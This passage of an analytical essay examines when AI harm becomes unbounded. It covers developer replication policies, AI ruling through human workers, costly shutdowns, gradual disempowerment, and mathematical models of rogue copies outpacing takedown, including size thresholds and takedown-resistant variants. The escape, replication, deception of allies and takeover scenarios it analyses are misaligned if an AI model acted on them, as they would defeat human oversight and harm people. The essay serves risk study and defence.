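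A small budget also doesn't limit *R*, the harm that continues after an agent has stopped, such as deaths from a pathogen it helped to make. A sponsored agent could cause such harm too, but an agent that nobody can stop has more time to cause it.

Once AI can pay for and copy itself online, the harm it does no longer has a definite end. That harm becomes catastrophic only if something more happens, such as the AI stealing on a large scale, gaining a large share of the economy, or obtaining a weapon.

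### How AI developers treat this threshold

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, once included this danger in their policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards, but both have since given it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then changed it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. They write that OpenAI moved it from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so the capability can no longer block a release. The companies' own documents largely support this account, with some qualifications.

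OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" much as ARC Evals did, but adds resisting shutdown and committing crimes that together cause severe harm. An earlier version covered this under a tracked category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI split that category. It continued to track AI self-improvement but made replication a research category, because it considered the threat models (accounts of how the capability would lead to severe harm) not yet mature enough for tracking. The only response the framework lists for replication is to make it a tracked category.

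A risk is tracked only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fraudster that takes $10,000 a day would need more than 50,000 years to cause that much damage, though a large population of agents might reach the threshold. The last criterion bears on the disagreement about online self-support, because a lineage that people cannot remove would be a harm with no remedy.

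Replication may still affect releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, lists loss of control as a risk. One example of its highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, though it calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

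OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave the Hugging Face incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticizes the demand for a mature threat model, arguing that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. He has a point, since an agent that adapts would by definition do things its developer had not listed. But a company that acts on every danger it cannot specify has no way to choose its safeguards, and OpenAI's criteria at least let people argue about what evidence would change the company's mind.

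Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that showed early signs of autonomous replication. The company began to change this in October 2024, when it decided that such signs should prompt only further testing and faster preparation. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it came to believe that replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

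The February 2026 version, a complete rewrite, has no threshold for replication. In the introduction, Anthropic attributes the rewrite to competition among developers, arguing that if one pauses to add safeguards while others press on, the least careful set the pace. This explains why Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry, but not why it left replication out. Anthropic's (2026) public log lists no revision up to version 3.3, in May 2026, that restores the threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

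The thresholds Anthropic kept in February concern chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. A model could do that on its developer's servers, without having its own money or copying itself elsewhere.

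## The view that correction can be lost while AI still needs people

People who have the means to stop an AI system will use them only if they are free to act and willing to accept the consequences. Some writers think people could lose that freedom or willingness while AI still depended on electricians, miners and chip workers. If so, harm could become open-ended long before AI was physically self-sufficient, and without any AI system having to make money online to sustain itself.

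### Ruling the people it needs

Rulers have always depended on their subjects. A medieval king's peasants could have starved him by withholding their grain together, but a peasant who did so alone risked losing his land or his life. He would also benefit from a successful rebellion even if he stayed at home. So the king only had to make refusal dangerous for each peasant separately.

An AI system that depended on human workers might be in the same position as the king. RAND's study was about whether AI could kill every human, but conquest requires far fewer deaths. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly nine million people, or one in 7,800, and the country surrendered. An AI system that won such a surrender could then spend decades having people build the robots that would replace them.

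An AI system without a body would need people to do the enforcing. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AI systems could recruit allies by deceiving, threatening or paying them, or by promising in good faith to treat them well after a takeover. These allies could rent servers and buy property, which would officially belong to humans, so the authorities would find it hard to see what happened there. If an AI system built up enough weapons and supporters at such a site, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

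Karnofsky's argument does not require AI to be cleverer than people, because he expects it to be numerous. He assumes that training the first system with human-level ability takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then supply

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

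of running time, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the strength of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Even if each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be about 30 million of them, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

The numbers matter only if the copies act together, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Some people hope that rival AI systems would keep each other in check. He replies that the total number and resources of AIs, compared with those of humans, matter more. But if half of the 300 million copies worked faithfully for people, the total would be the same and the AIs would have no such advantage. His estimate shows what a united population of AIs could do, but it gives no reason to expect AIs to unite.

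An AI system that ruled through people would also depend on its guards as much as on its electricians, and guards can change sides, as a king's can. Somebody might eventually bring such a regime down, as a defender of the bounded-harm view could argue, but nobody could be sure when. Some dictators with the same weakness have ruled for decades. An AI ruler as capable as Karnofsky supposes would also not grow old, which removes the fight over succession, and it could assign a copy to watch each person who mattered.

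No AI system has ever held power over a workforce, so the evidence comes from history and is only loosely analogous. AI agents already hire people for small jobs, but those people are free to quit.

Cotra concedes that AI could hold control while people still did key jobs, and she adds in Planned Obsolescence that a takeover need not end in extinction. She considered a more direct milestone, the point at which AI systems could take over if they worked together, but found it too hard to say what counts as a takeover. She chose self-sufficiency partly because it is easier to define. Self-sufficiency is a better guide to when AI could kill everyone and still sustain itself than to when people could lose control.

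### When switching AI off costs too much

People might also keep the ability to shut AI down but never use it, because too much had come to depend on AI. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by a single author at MIRI, the institute Soares leads, gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Once the hospital has adopted AI, removing it would mean letting 100 more patients die each week.

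Suppose that doctors suspect a hidden fault in the system. Let *p* be the chance that the fault exists, *L* the harm it would eventually do, and *C* the cost of switching the system off to check. Switching off is worth it when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the fault would kill 10,000 people and the check takes four weeks, the shutdown leads to 400 deaths and makes sense if the chance of a fault is above 4%. If the AI later improves until it saves 1,000 extra patients a week, the same check leads to 4,000 deaths, and the chance has to be above 40%. The doctors now have to think a fault is ten times as likely to justify the same check, even though the system is no safer.

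Real decisions are likely to be worse than this calculation implies, because the deaths from a shutdown are certain and visible while the fault is only suspected. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses methods from safety engineering, describes managers who can see that a system should go offline but are unwilling to act. Their revenue or an essential service may depend on it. They may also have staked their reputations on the project, making it harder to admit that anything is wrong.

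Large-scale shutdowns would also need many people to agree. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes in his honour. According to the MIRI essay, critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The essay also cites the 2003 blackout in and around New York, which lasted 29 hours and killed as many as 90 people, and the 2021 Texas grid failure, which killed some 700. A politician who proposed to cause a similar blackout on purpose, to counter a threat that half the country did not believe in, would struggle to win support.

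The author suggests that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931. The Cloudflare failure of November 2025 is some evidence against this, since it had much milder effects than a major blackout. The comparison would be fairer if AI ran the power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind, in which AI systems that manage energy begin to block human intervention. In the scenario, governments remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services then get worse and unrest grows.

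Competition makes this dependence hard to avoid. The MIRI essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its system blindly, makes many more trades and earns much more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the next step, in which AI-managed businesses set the pace and their rivals need still more AI to keep up, without anyone deciding to give up control.

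But depending on AI in general is different from depending on one AI system. A shutdown sacrifices only the benefit that the best available substitute can't provide. If the hospital could switch to a rival model that saved 190 patients a week, the four-week check would lead to 40 deaths instead of 400, and a suspicion of 0.4% would justify it. The MIRI essay notes that AI is making it cheaper to move from one product to another, which supports the other side of the argument. Similarly, *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that any international restraint on AI development should ideally let existing systems keep running, so that governments would have less to lose by agreeing to it. Such a restraint would address danger from the next generation of models but not from a model already in use.

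Substitutes also fail if people distrust every AI model, for example because they suspect that all of them share a flaw. Then the only fallback is human skill, which fades without practice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that once AI passes a critical level of ability, people may stop practising a skill and the loss may become very hard to reverse. In the model, a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of unaided practice to recover. That figure deserves little weight, because the paper warns that current evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but not the model's predicted thresholds, and because a real society would have textbooks, recordings and retired experts to learn from.

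### Gradual disempowerment

In the cases of the ruler and the faulty hospital system, people would want to act if they could. Dependence might also gradually reduce human influence without any one system behaving badly enough to be worth stopping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment" and argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even step-by-step improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state.

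Institutions have needed people to run them, and a government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy was a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Losses of human control in one area would also make losses in another more likely, because whoever grew rich from AI could use the money to influence politics and culture.

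People could lose the ability to correct AI while it still needs some of them, because that need could be very uneven. Workers whom the economy needs can strike, but if Cotra is about right that AI systems need 1% of humanity or less, the other 99% would have no labour to withhold. The workers AI did need could be well paid and quite satisfied with the arrangement.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of Alignment Forum notes that its author calls very rough, disputes the economic step of the argument. It argues that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The author also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few states and AI companies would lose power against their will,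 since there are only dozens of them, they would have AI advisers to warn them, and they could agree to compete less fiercely. The author guesses that if AI reliably did what people intended, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with bad goals.

This is a good argument that somebody would stay in charge. It is less reassuring about correction, because the people in charge would be a small group whose income came from AI, and they might keep running a system that harmed everyone else. The author agrees that concentrated power is a serious risk. The notes also sketch a version of the scenario that the author found more convincing than expected, in which companies gain from using AI systems that serve people's interests imperfectly, and most customers prefer assistants that play down the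 danger. Careful people then lose ground to careless ones without anyone seizing power.

Another objection is that people in these scenarios put up too little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only reinforces the decline. Historically, people have fought disruptive machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict and reversals. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and investors who depend on AI for their livelihoods and defend its expansion. Resistance therefore makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it could fail, and the loyalists would make any shutdown harder.

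There is a little evidence about how the process might begin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with autonomous agents. If an assistant made its users more productive while steering their work away from what they value, those teams could still outcompete other people. People would still hold every job, so counting jobs lost to AI would not reveal the problem.

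### Damage that a shutdown cannot undo

An AI system can do lasting damage without ruling anyone or becoming indispensable. A pathogen released with its help would keep spreading after the system was switched off. If 100 people had caught the disease by then and the number doubled every four days, 12,800 would have caught it four weeks later. Almost all of that harm falls under *R*, the harm that comes after correction.

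Defenders of the bounded-harm view can reply that epidemics end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. They argue that anyone who claims a disaster would lead to extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail.

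Some damage has no natural end, though. If an AI system published the weights of a dangerous model the day before its shutdown, nobody could recall the copies, and criminals could use them for as long as the model was useful. *R* would then keep growing even though the system had depended on people for everything and had stopped when they wanted it to. Only preventing the act reliably protects against such harm, because correcting the system cannot stop damage that no longer depends on it.

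### Kokotajlo's point of no return

All this makes it hard to say when people have lost control. A visible takeover could come long after anyone could have prevented it. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) defined the *point of no return* as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. He was thinking partly of career planning. Someone who spends fifteen years preparing to work on the problem will be too late if that day comes in ten, even if AI doesn't take political control for twenty.

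He gives three examples in which the point has passed although AI does not yet rule. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman agent, but nobody knows how to give such agents good goals, and there is no time to persuade other developers not to release their own. In another, many weaker AI systems earn so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of positions of power. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. AI could still need millions of human workers in all three.

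If the last chance to act comes before the harm is visible, the date of the harm is a poor guide to when to start. Suppose opponents of regulation will be too strong to defeat after 2032, a good law takes three years to pass and enforce, and the harm becomes obvious in 2036. Work on the law then has to begin by 2029, seven years before most people see a reason for it.

The definition depends on whose point of no return is meant and what they can do. A group of researchers with no political influence may pass its point of no return years before a government does. For the present question, the term is more useful if it means the moment after which nobody can regain control. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

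His second and third examples rest on predictions about politics, which can change quickly. A law that has no chance this year may pass within weeks of a disaster, and the resistance that Jedlička describes could reopen a question that seemed settled. So "no return" may often mean only that return is very unlikely. This objection applies less to the first example, because if a rival released an agent that nobody could control, a change of opinion would come too late. In every case, people could recognise the point of no return with confidence only after passing it, so it cannot warn them in time.

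### What the bounded-harm view can keep

An AI system that rules its workers still needs them alive, and so does one that nobody dares to switch off. The argument that AI would destroy itself by killing everyone therefore holds despite these objections, as long as the system aims to keep running. But people's survival does not mean they can correct the system, because they may be unable to stop it if they are coerced or if stopping it would do them too much harm.

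While an AI regime depends on people, they have a way to regain control that they would lose if it became physically self-sufficient. People who still ran the power stations could in principle stop work together and bring the regime down, but a strike would achieve nothing against an AI that ran its own power stations. Harm under a dependent regime could therefore end, but this would not be guaranteed, and harm is bounded only if it is guaranteed to end. The chances would depend on such things as whether the workers knew whom they were working for and whether they could talk to each other unobserved.

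People can improve their chances while they are still in charge. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly work without AI to keep their skills. In the hospital example, staff who practised enough to save 150 patients a week without AI, instead of 100, would halve the number of lives lost by switching the system off. A 2% chance of a fault would then justify a check, rather than 4%.

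## Whether there is a sharp crossing point

Gradualists doubt that AI would suddenly become able to sustain itself without people, or that an online agent would suddenly become able to spread faster than people can remove it. They expect AI to need people a little less each year, sooner in some industries than in others, so that even in hindsight nobody could name the day it became self-sustaining.

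### Independence by degrees

Cotra, who proposed the strictest milestone, does not expect anyone to be able to tell when AI reaches it. In a note to her article in Planned Obsolescence, she predicts an "ambiguous period" in which AI systems do most of the research, there are many robots, and people still do scattered tasks in AI production, but no one knows how replaceable those people are. Whether they are replaceable may have no definite answer, because it depends on how long the machines would have to learn. If the last technicians at a chip factory disappeared, robots might botch the work for six months and then master it. In that case, AI could manage without the technicians only if the spare parts lasted six months.

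In their debate, Cotra and Lee both expect AI to need fewer and less skilled people before it needs none. Lee thinks an AI system could run a society through people wearing earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. If he is right, a government that checked only for full self-sufficiency would miss at least ten years in which its position steadily got worse. Cotra thinks one or more of these weaker milestones will matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

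Independence online also comes by degrees rather than all at once, as in the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe. METR, Cotra's employer, has also treated it as a matter of degree. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that in 2026 METR expected "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months".

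Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add that people would adapt in the meantime. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because firms must reorganise their work around it and wait for evidence that it is reliable. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Regulators can use such delays to learn. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge that automated trading may have contributed to, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of humanity's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to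 do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor briefly consider an AI agent that escapes and copies itself. They class this as misalignment, where a system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. They would defend against it mainly with measures that also work against criminals, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure. They also expect organisations to catch badly behaved systems in minor jobs before trusting them with major ones.

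This argument is persuasive about AI that people choose to adopt. A hospital can take ten years to hand a decision over to a machine, testing it throughout. But a rogue agent does not need anyone to adopt it. How far it spreads depends on how quickly it can obtain servers and how quickly people can remove it, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories does little to change either. For this kind of harm, the case for adaptation depends on defenders improving fast enough.

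Although Qu and colleagues speak of a spectrum, they hold that a family of copies persists once new copies appear faster than people remove the old ones. That condition implies a threshold. Even if both rates changed gradually, one would still overtake the other on a particular day.

### Copying against takedown

Suppose that each running copy of a rogue agent sets up *a* further copies per day on average, while people find and remove a share *b* of the running copies each day (the *takedown rate*). If there are *N₀* copies at the start, the number after *t* days is

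$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(a-b)t}$$

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) starts from an equation of the same form, which ecologists have long used for living populations.

To get from copies to harm, count *copy-days*, where one copy running for one day is one copy-day. If every copy does the same amount of harm each day, total harm is proportional to total copy-days. When *b* is larger than *a*, the total over all time is

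$$\int_0^{\infty} N(t)\,dt = \frac{N_0}{b-a}$$

Otherwise the total has no limit.

The rates below are illustrative, not estimates for a real system. The population starts at 100 copies and *a* is 0.10, so each copy sets up a new one about every ten days. If the takedown rate is 0.12, a copy lasts a little over eight days on average and leaves 0.83 successors. The population shrinks by about 2% a day and accumulates 100/0.02, or 5,000, copy-days in total. If the takedown rate is 0.08, a copy lasts twelve and a half days on average and leaves 1.25 successors. There are about 148,000 copies after a year, and total copy-days keep rising without limit. If each copy steals $10 a day, the shrinking population steals $50,000 before it disappears, while the growing one steals about $74 million in its first year.

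| Takedown rate *b* | Copies at day 30 | Copies after a year | Copy-days in the first year | Copy-days over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 55 | Fewer than 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.11 | 74 | 3 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 36,500 | No limit |
| 0.09 | 135 | 3,800 | 375,000 | No limit |
| 0.08 | 182 | 148,000 | 7.4 million | No limit |

At day 30 the shrinking population has 55 copies and the growing one has 182. The difference would be clear to investigators who could count running copies, but they mostly know about the copies they have removed. In the first month they would remove about 270 copies in the shrinking case and about 330 in the growing case. For the first ten days they would remove fewer copies per day in the growing case than in the shrinking case, so the growing population could look like the smaller problem.

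The last column supports those who believe in a threshold, since the total is finite above a takedown rate of 0.10 and infinite at or below it. But the finite totals climb steadily as the rate falls toward 0.10, from 10,000 copy-days at 0.11 to 100,000 at 0.101 and a million at 0.1001. The first-year column supports the gradualists, because harm in the first year grows very quickly as the takedown rate falls but doesn't jump at 0.10 or anywhere else. So the disagreement is partly about the period being considered. Someone worried about the next three months can ignore the threshold and try to raise *b*, but someone worried about the next thirty years has to take the threshold into account.

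### Luck, and repeated escapes

The formula describes averages, and a small population may stray a long way from its average. Suppose a single copy escapes, and let *x* be the chance that its whole line eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability *b*/(*a*+*b*), or copying, with probability *a*/(*a*+*b*). If it copies itself, there are two lines, and both have to die out. So

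$$x = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,x^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *b*/*a*. When copying is faster than takedown, the correct one is *b*/*a*, which is 0.8 for a copying rate of 0.10 and a takedown rate of 0.08. A single escaped copy and its descendants therefore still have an 80% chance of dying out, because people may happen to remove them all while there are few. The probability that ten copies all die out is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. For 100 copies it is about two in ten billion.

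*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports simulations of an agent that launches further agents, with each launch needing approval. When agents left an average of 0.9 successors, no run reached 100,000 agents. At an average of 1.1, 21% of runs did, so escape was possible above the threshold but not likely. With three successors per agent, populations that escaped took a median of eleven generations to reach 100,000, which would be less than four months at ten days per generation.

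A fixed budget on total launches contained even a growing population in the same work. A company can impose such a budget on agents that run on its own machines, but nobody can impose one on copies that rent servers from dozens of different hosts.

People are much less likely to stay lucky through a series of accidents than through one. If a single copy escapes on each of five occasions, and each copy has a 20% chance of founding a lasting line, the chance that at least one line survives is 67%. After ten escapes, it is 89%.

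If copies keep escaping, the harm can continue indefinitely even when takedown is faster than copying. The figure of 5,000 copy-days was for 100 escaped copies with no further escapes. Suppose instead that one new copy escapes every day, with a daily copying rate of 0.10 and a daily takedown rate of 0.12. Each escaped copy and its descendants account for 50 copy-days on average, and every line eventually dies out. But because new copies keep escaping, the population settles at around 50 and the harm never ends.

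Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a general version of this. In his model, which counts generations instead of days, the total number of unauthorised agents over all generations is finite only if the total number of new escapes is finite. It isn't enough for escapes to become rarer. If there is on average one escape in the first generation, half of one in the second, a third of one in the third and so on, the rate falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

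Cadotte also considers a company whose permitted agents multiply while a small, fixed share of them goes rogue in each generation. The number of rogue agents then grows as fast as the permitted population, even though each one leaves fewer than one successor on average. This is relevant to the kind of loss-of-control concern raised in the *International AI Safety Report*, because investigators could trace and shut down every rogue agent and still face more of them each year. To keep harm bounded, people would have to remove rogue agents faster than they multiply and also reduce new escapes towards zero quickly enough.

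### A ceiling on the number of copies

No population of copies could really grow for ever, because servers would run short as well as customers. Suppose the available compute could hold at most *K* copies, and that copying slows down as it fills:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - bN$$

The population stops growing when copying has slowed to the takedown rate, which happens at

$$N^{*} = K\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

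With *K* at 10,000, copying at 0.10 and takedown at 0.08, this gives 2,000 copies. The population would be close to that after a year. At $10 per copy per day, it would then steal $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. The daily harm would level off, but the total would keep growing without limit. All 2,000 copies could still be lost by chance, but at these rates the average time until that happened would be far longer than the age of the universe.

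The ceiling on available compute weakens the idea of a sharp line. With a takedown rate of 0.099, just too low to eliminate the copies, their number settles at only 100. At 0.09 it settles at 1,000, at 0.05 at 5,000, and with no takedown the copies fill all the available compute. The long-run severity of the problem therefore rises smoothly from zero as takedown slows. Crossing the line still abruptly changes whether the harm ever ends, but not how severe it is on a given day.

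### When size changes the odds

So far we have assumed that 100 copies and 10,000 copies face the same takedown rate, and that having more copies does not help each one multiply. If either assumption fails, whether the population grows or dies out can depend on its size.

Takedown teams might, for instance, be able to remove at most 12 copies a day, however many there are. In that case, a population of 100 copies, which adds about 10 a day, is gone in 18 days. A population of 140 adds 14 a day at first, and by day 30 it has more than 500 copies and is adding about 50 a day while the team still removes only 12. The dividing line is 120 copies. The agent and the team are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on how many copies there were when the team started work.

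Cooperation among the copies could have the same effect. Crawley and Tanaka imagine agents that work together on each attempt to add members to their group. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* the number of new members it adds per existing member, and *μ* the share of members lost in the meantime. The group grows when

$$\kappa p > \mu$$

that is, when *p* is above *μ*/*κ*. If the agents work separately, their chance of success does not depend on how many there are, and neither does the answer. If they share out the work and pool discoveries, *p* rises with the size of the group, and a group that would decline at one size can grow at another. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after the ecologist W. C. Allee, who with his colleague Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

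Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to hold its numbers. They assume that each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, which they express as a "collaboration gain" of 0.035. The critical size is then

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16 \times \left(\frac{1-0.10}{1-0.20}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463$$

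A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them fail to sustain themselves and might conclude that the model was safe, but 500 copies of the same model would succeed.

The figure of 463 depends heavily on the collaboration gain. Halving the gain raises the critical size to about 13,400, and doubling it lowers the size to 86. So even if such a threshold exists, finding it would require very precise measurements. Crawley and Tanaka say their theory does not show whether current agents are near one. The evidence that success rises with group size comes from other tasks, such as reproducing software, where researchers have tested up to 1,024 agents. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16, although the company has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase group sizes gradually in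 controlled settings and estimate the critical size again for each new model.

Cadotte reaches a related result with two kinds of agent that help each other reproduce. Either kind alone shrinks by a quarter every generation. Starting from one unit of each, the two together number about 128 after fifteen generations, whereas a single kind alone would shrink to about a hundredth of its starting size. If both kinds are scarce enough, though, they decline even together.

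A critical size makes the transition much more abrupt than in the simple model, but it could also help defenders. Without a critical size, a growing population that loses 99% of its copies in one operation would recover in about 230 days at a net growth rate of 2% a day, unless so few copies remain that they die out by chance. With a critical size, the same operation could leave the population too small to sustain itself, and ordinary takedown would then remove the rest. A fast early response would matter a great deal in either case, but with a critical size it could determine whether the population survives.

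### What the model leaves out

In the model, every copy does the same amount of harm every day. Victims may instead grow wary, as in the earlier fraud example. If harm per copy halves every 30 days (a fall of about 2.3% a day) while the number of copies grows by 2% a day, total daily harm slowly declines. The sum over all time is then finite, equivalent to about 32,000 copy-days at the original level of harm, even though the copies never disappear. Harm per copy could also rise if a larger group became capable of crimes that a small one could not commit.

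The model also doesn't let defenders learn, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Suppose the takedown rate starts at 0.08 and improves by 0.0002 a day, reaching 0.10 after 100 days and continuing to rise. The population peaks at about 270 copies on day 100, falls back to its original 100 by day 200, and then disappears. The total is about 44,000 copy-days. On day 1 this population is already over the line, and with fixed rates its harm would have no limit, but modest, steady improvement is enough to end it. So crossing the line can be reversible, as long as people are still free to improve their takedown rate and the copies do not improve as quickly.

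Organisations do learn from incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists changes made after the July 2026 intrusion, including tighter admission controls and alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But this is one company's account of its own improvements, and it concerns detecting intruders on its own machines. Finding copies of an AI that have spread to other people's servers is a different problem, and no single company is responsible for it.

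Changing the rules can also backfire. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would wipe out the population if left in place, but switching back and forth between them doubles the population every generation. This can happen if each set of rules stops one kind of agent from reproducing but lets another kind keep producing agents of the first kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour making AI widely available, including through open-weight models, so that defenders can use it, but they acknowledge that this risks releasing an uncontrollable system if they are wrong about how capable AI will become. In terms of the model, open weights could raise the takedown rate by giving defenders better tools, but could also raise the copying rate because nobody has to steal the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor give no way to tell which effect would be larger.

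The crossing point would also move if the agents change. They would not have to be clever, because takedown leaves behind whatever is hardest to take down, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Suppose that 99 of the original 100 copies face a takedown rate of 0.12, and one has a variation that lowers its rate to 0.08 and passes to its descendants. On average, the population falls to about 20 by day 115, which would look like success to the people removing it. The variant's descendants then take over, and the population reaches nearly 1,500 by the end of the year. These figures are averages over two different outcomes. Four times out of five, the variant's line dies out early and the rest of the population dies out too. In the remaining case, the rebound is about five times as large as the average.

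This example shows that a slow, steady decline is weaker evidence of success than it appears. Investigators would need to check whether the copies they are still finding differ from those they found at the start.

Finally, the takedown rate should rise as the population grows, because more victims complain and more hosts notice strange customers. If it starts at 0.08 for very small populations and rises by 0.01 for every 1,000 copies, it reaches the copying rate at 2,000 copies, and the population settles there. The ceiling on compute gave the same result, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether growth slows because servers run out or because people pay more attention.

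If people lose interest as the copies become scarce, takedowns can keep the population small without ever eliminating it, because the copies then recover. Whether the harm ends depends on how well people find the last few dozen copies, when hardly anyone is complaining about them. A takedown rate measured during a crisis, when newspapers and governments are involved, would overestimate how quickly those last copies would be removed.

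### A line inside the ambiguous period

Physical self-sufficiency involves the same comparison of rates, but for machines instead of copies. Suppose that 10% of the world's chips, robots and generators wear out each year. If AI-run factories could replace 11% a year without human help, the stock of machines would grow and Cotra's definition would be fully met. If they could replace only 9%, the stock would shrink and the definition would not be met. There could be a definite line somewhere in Cotra's ambiguous period, but people would pass it without knowing, for the same reason that they would miss "adequacy".

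For many purposes, it would hardly matter which side of the crossing point AI systems were on. A stock of machines that shrank by 1% a year would take 69 years to halve, which is long enough for many of the goals an AI system might have.

Online, the rates apply per day, so a small difference between them matters far sooner. In the table, a takedown rate one percentage point above the copying rate leaves 3 copies after one year, while a rate one point below it leaves 3,800.

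## Whether AI systems can earn their own running costs

In the last section's arithmetic, copies multiplied at a fixed rate and cost nothing to run. But every copy needs a machine, and an agent that rents its machines must pay for them. If it can't, it stops when its money runs out, without anyone having to track it down. So the case for an online threshold depends largely on whether an agent can keep earning more than it spends without a sponsor.

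### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected income over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs over the same period:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side of the condition is expected revenue, and the right side is the cost of inference (running the model to produce its answers), outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The condition concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. For example, an agent with two days' rent in reserve will run out if it goes three days without a sale.

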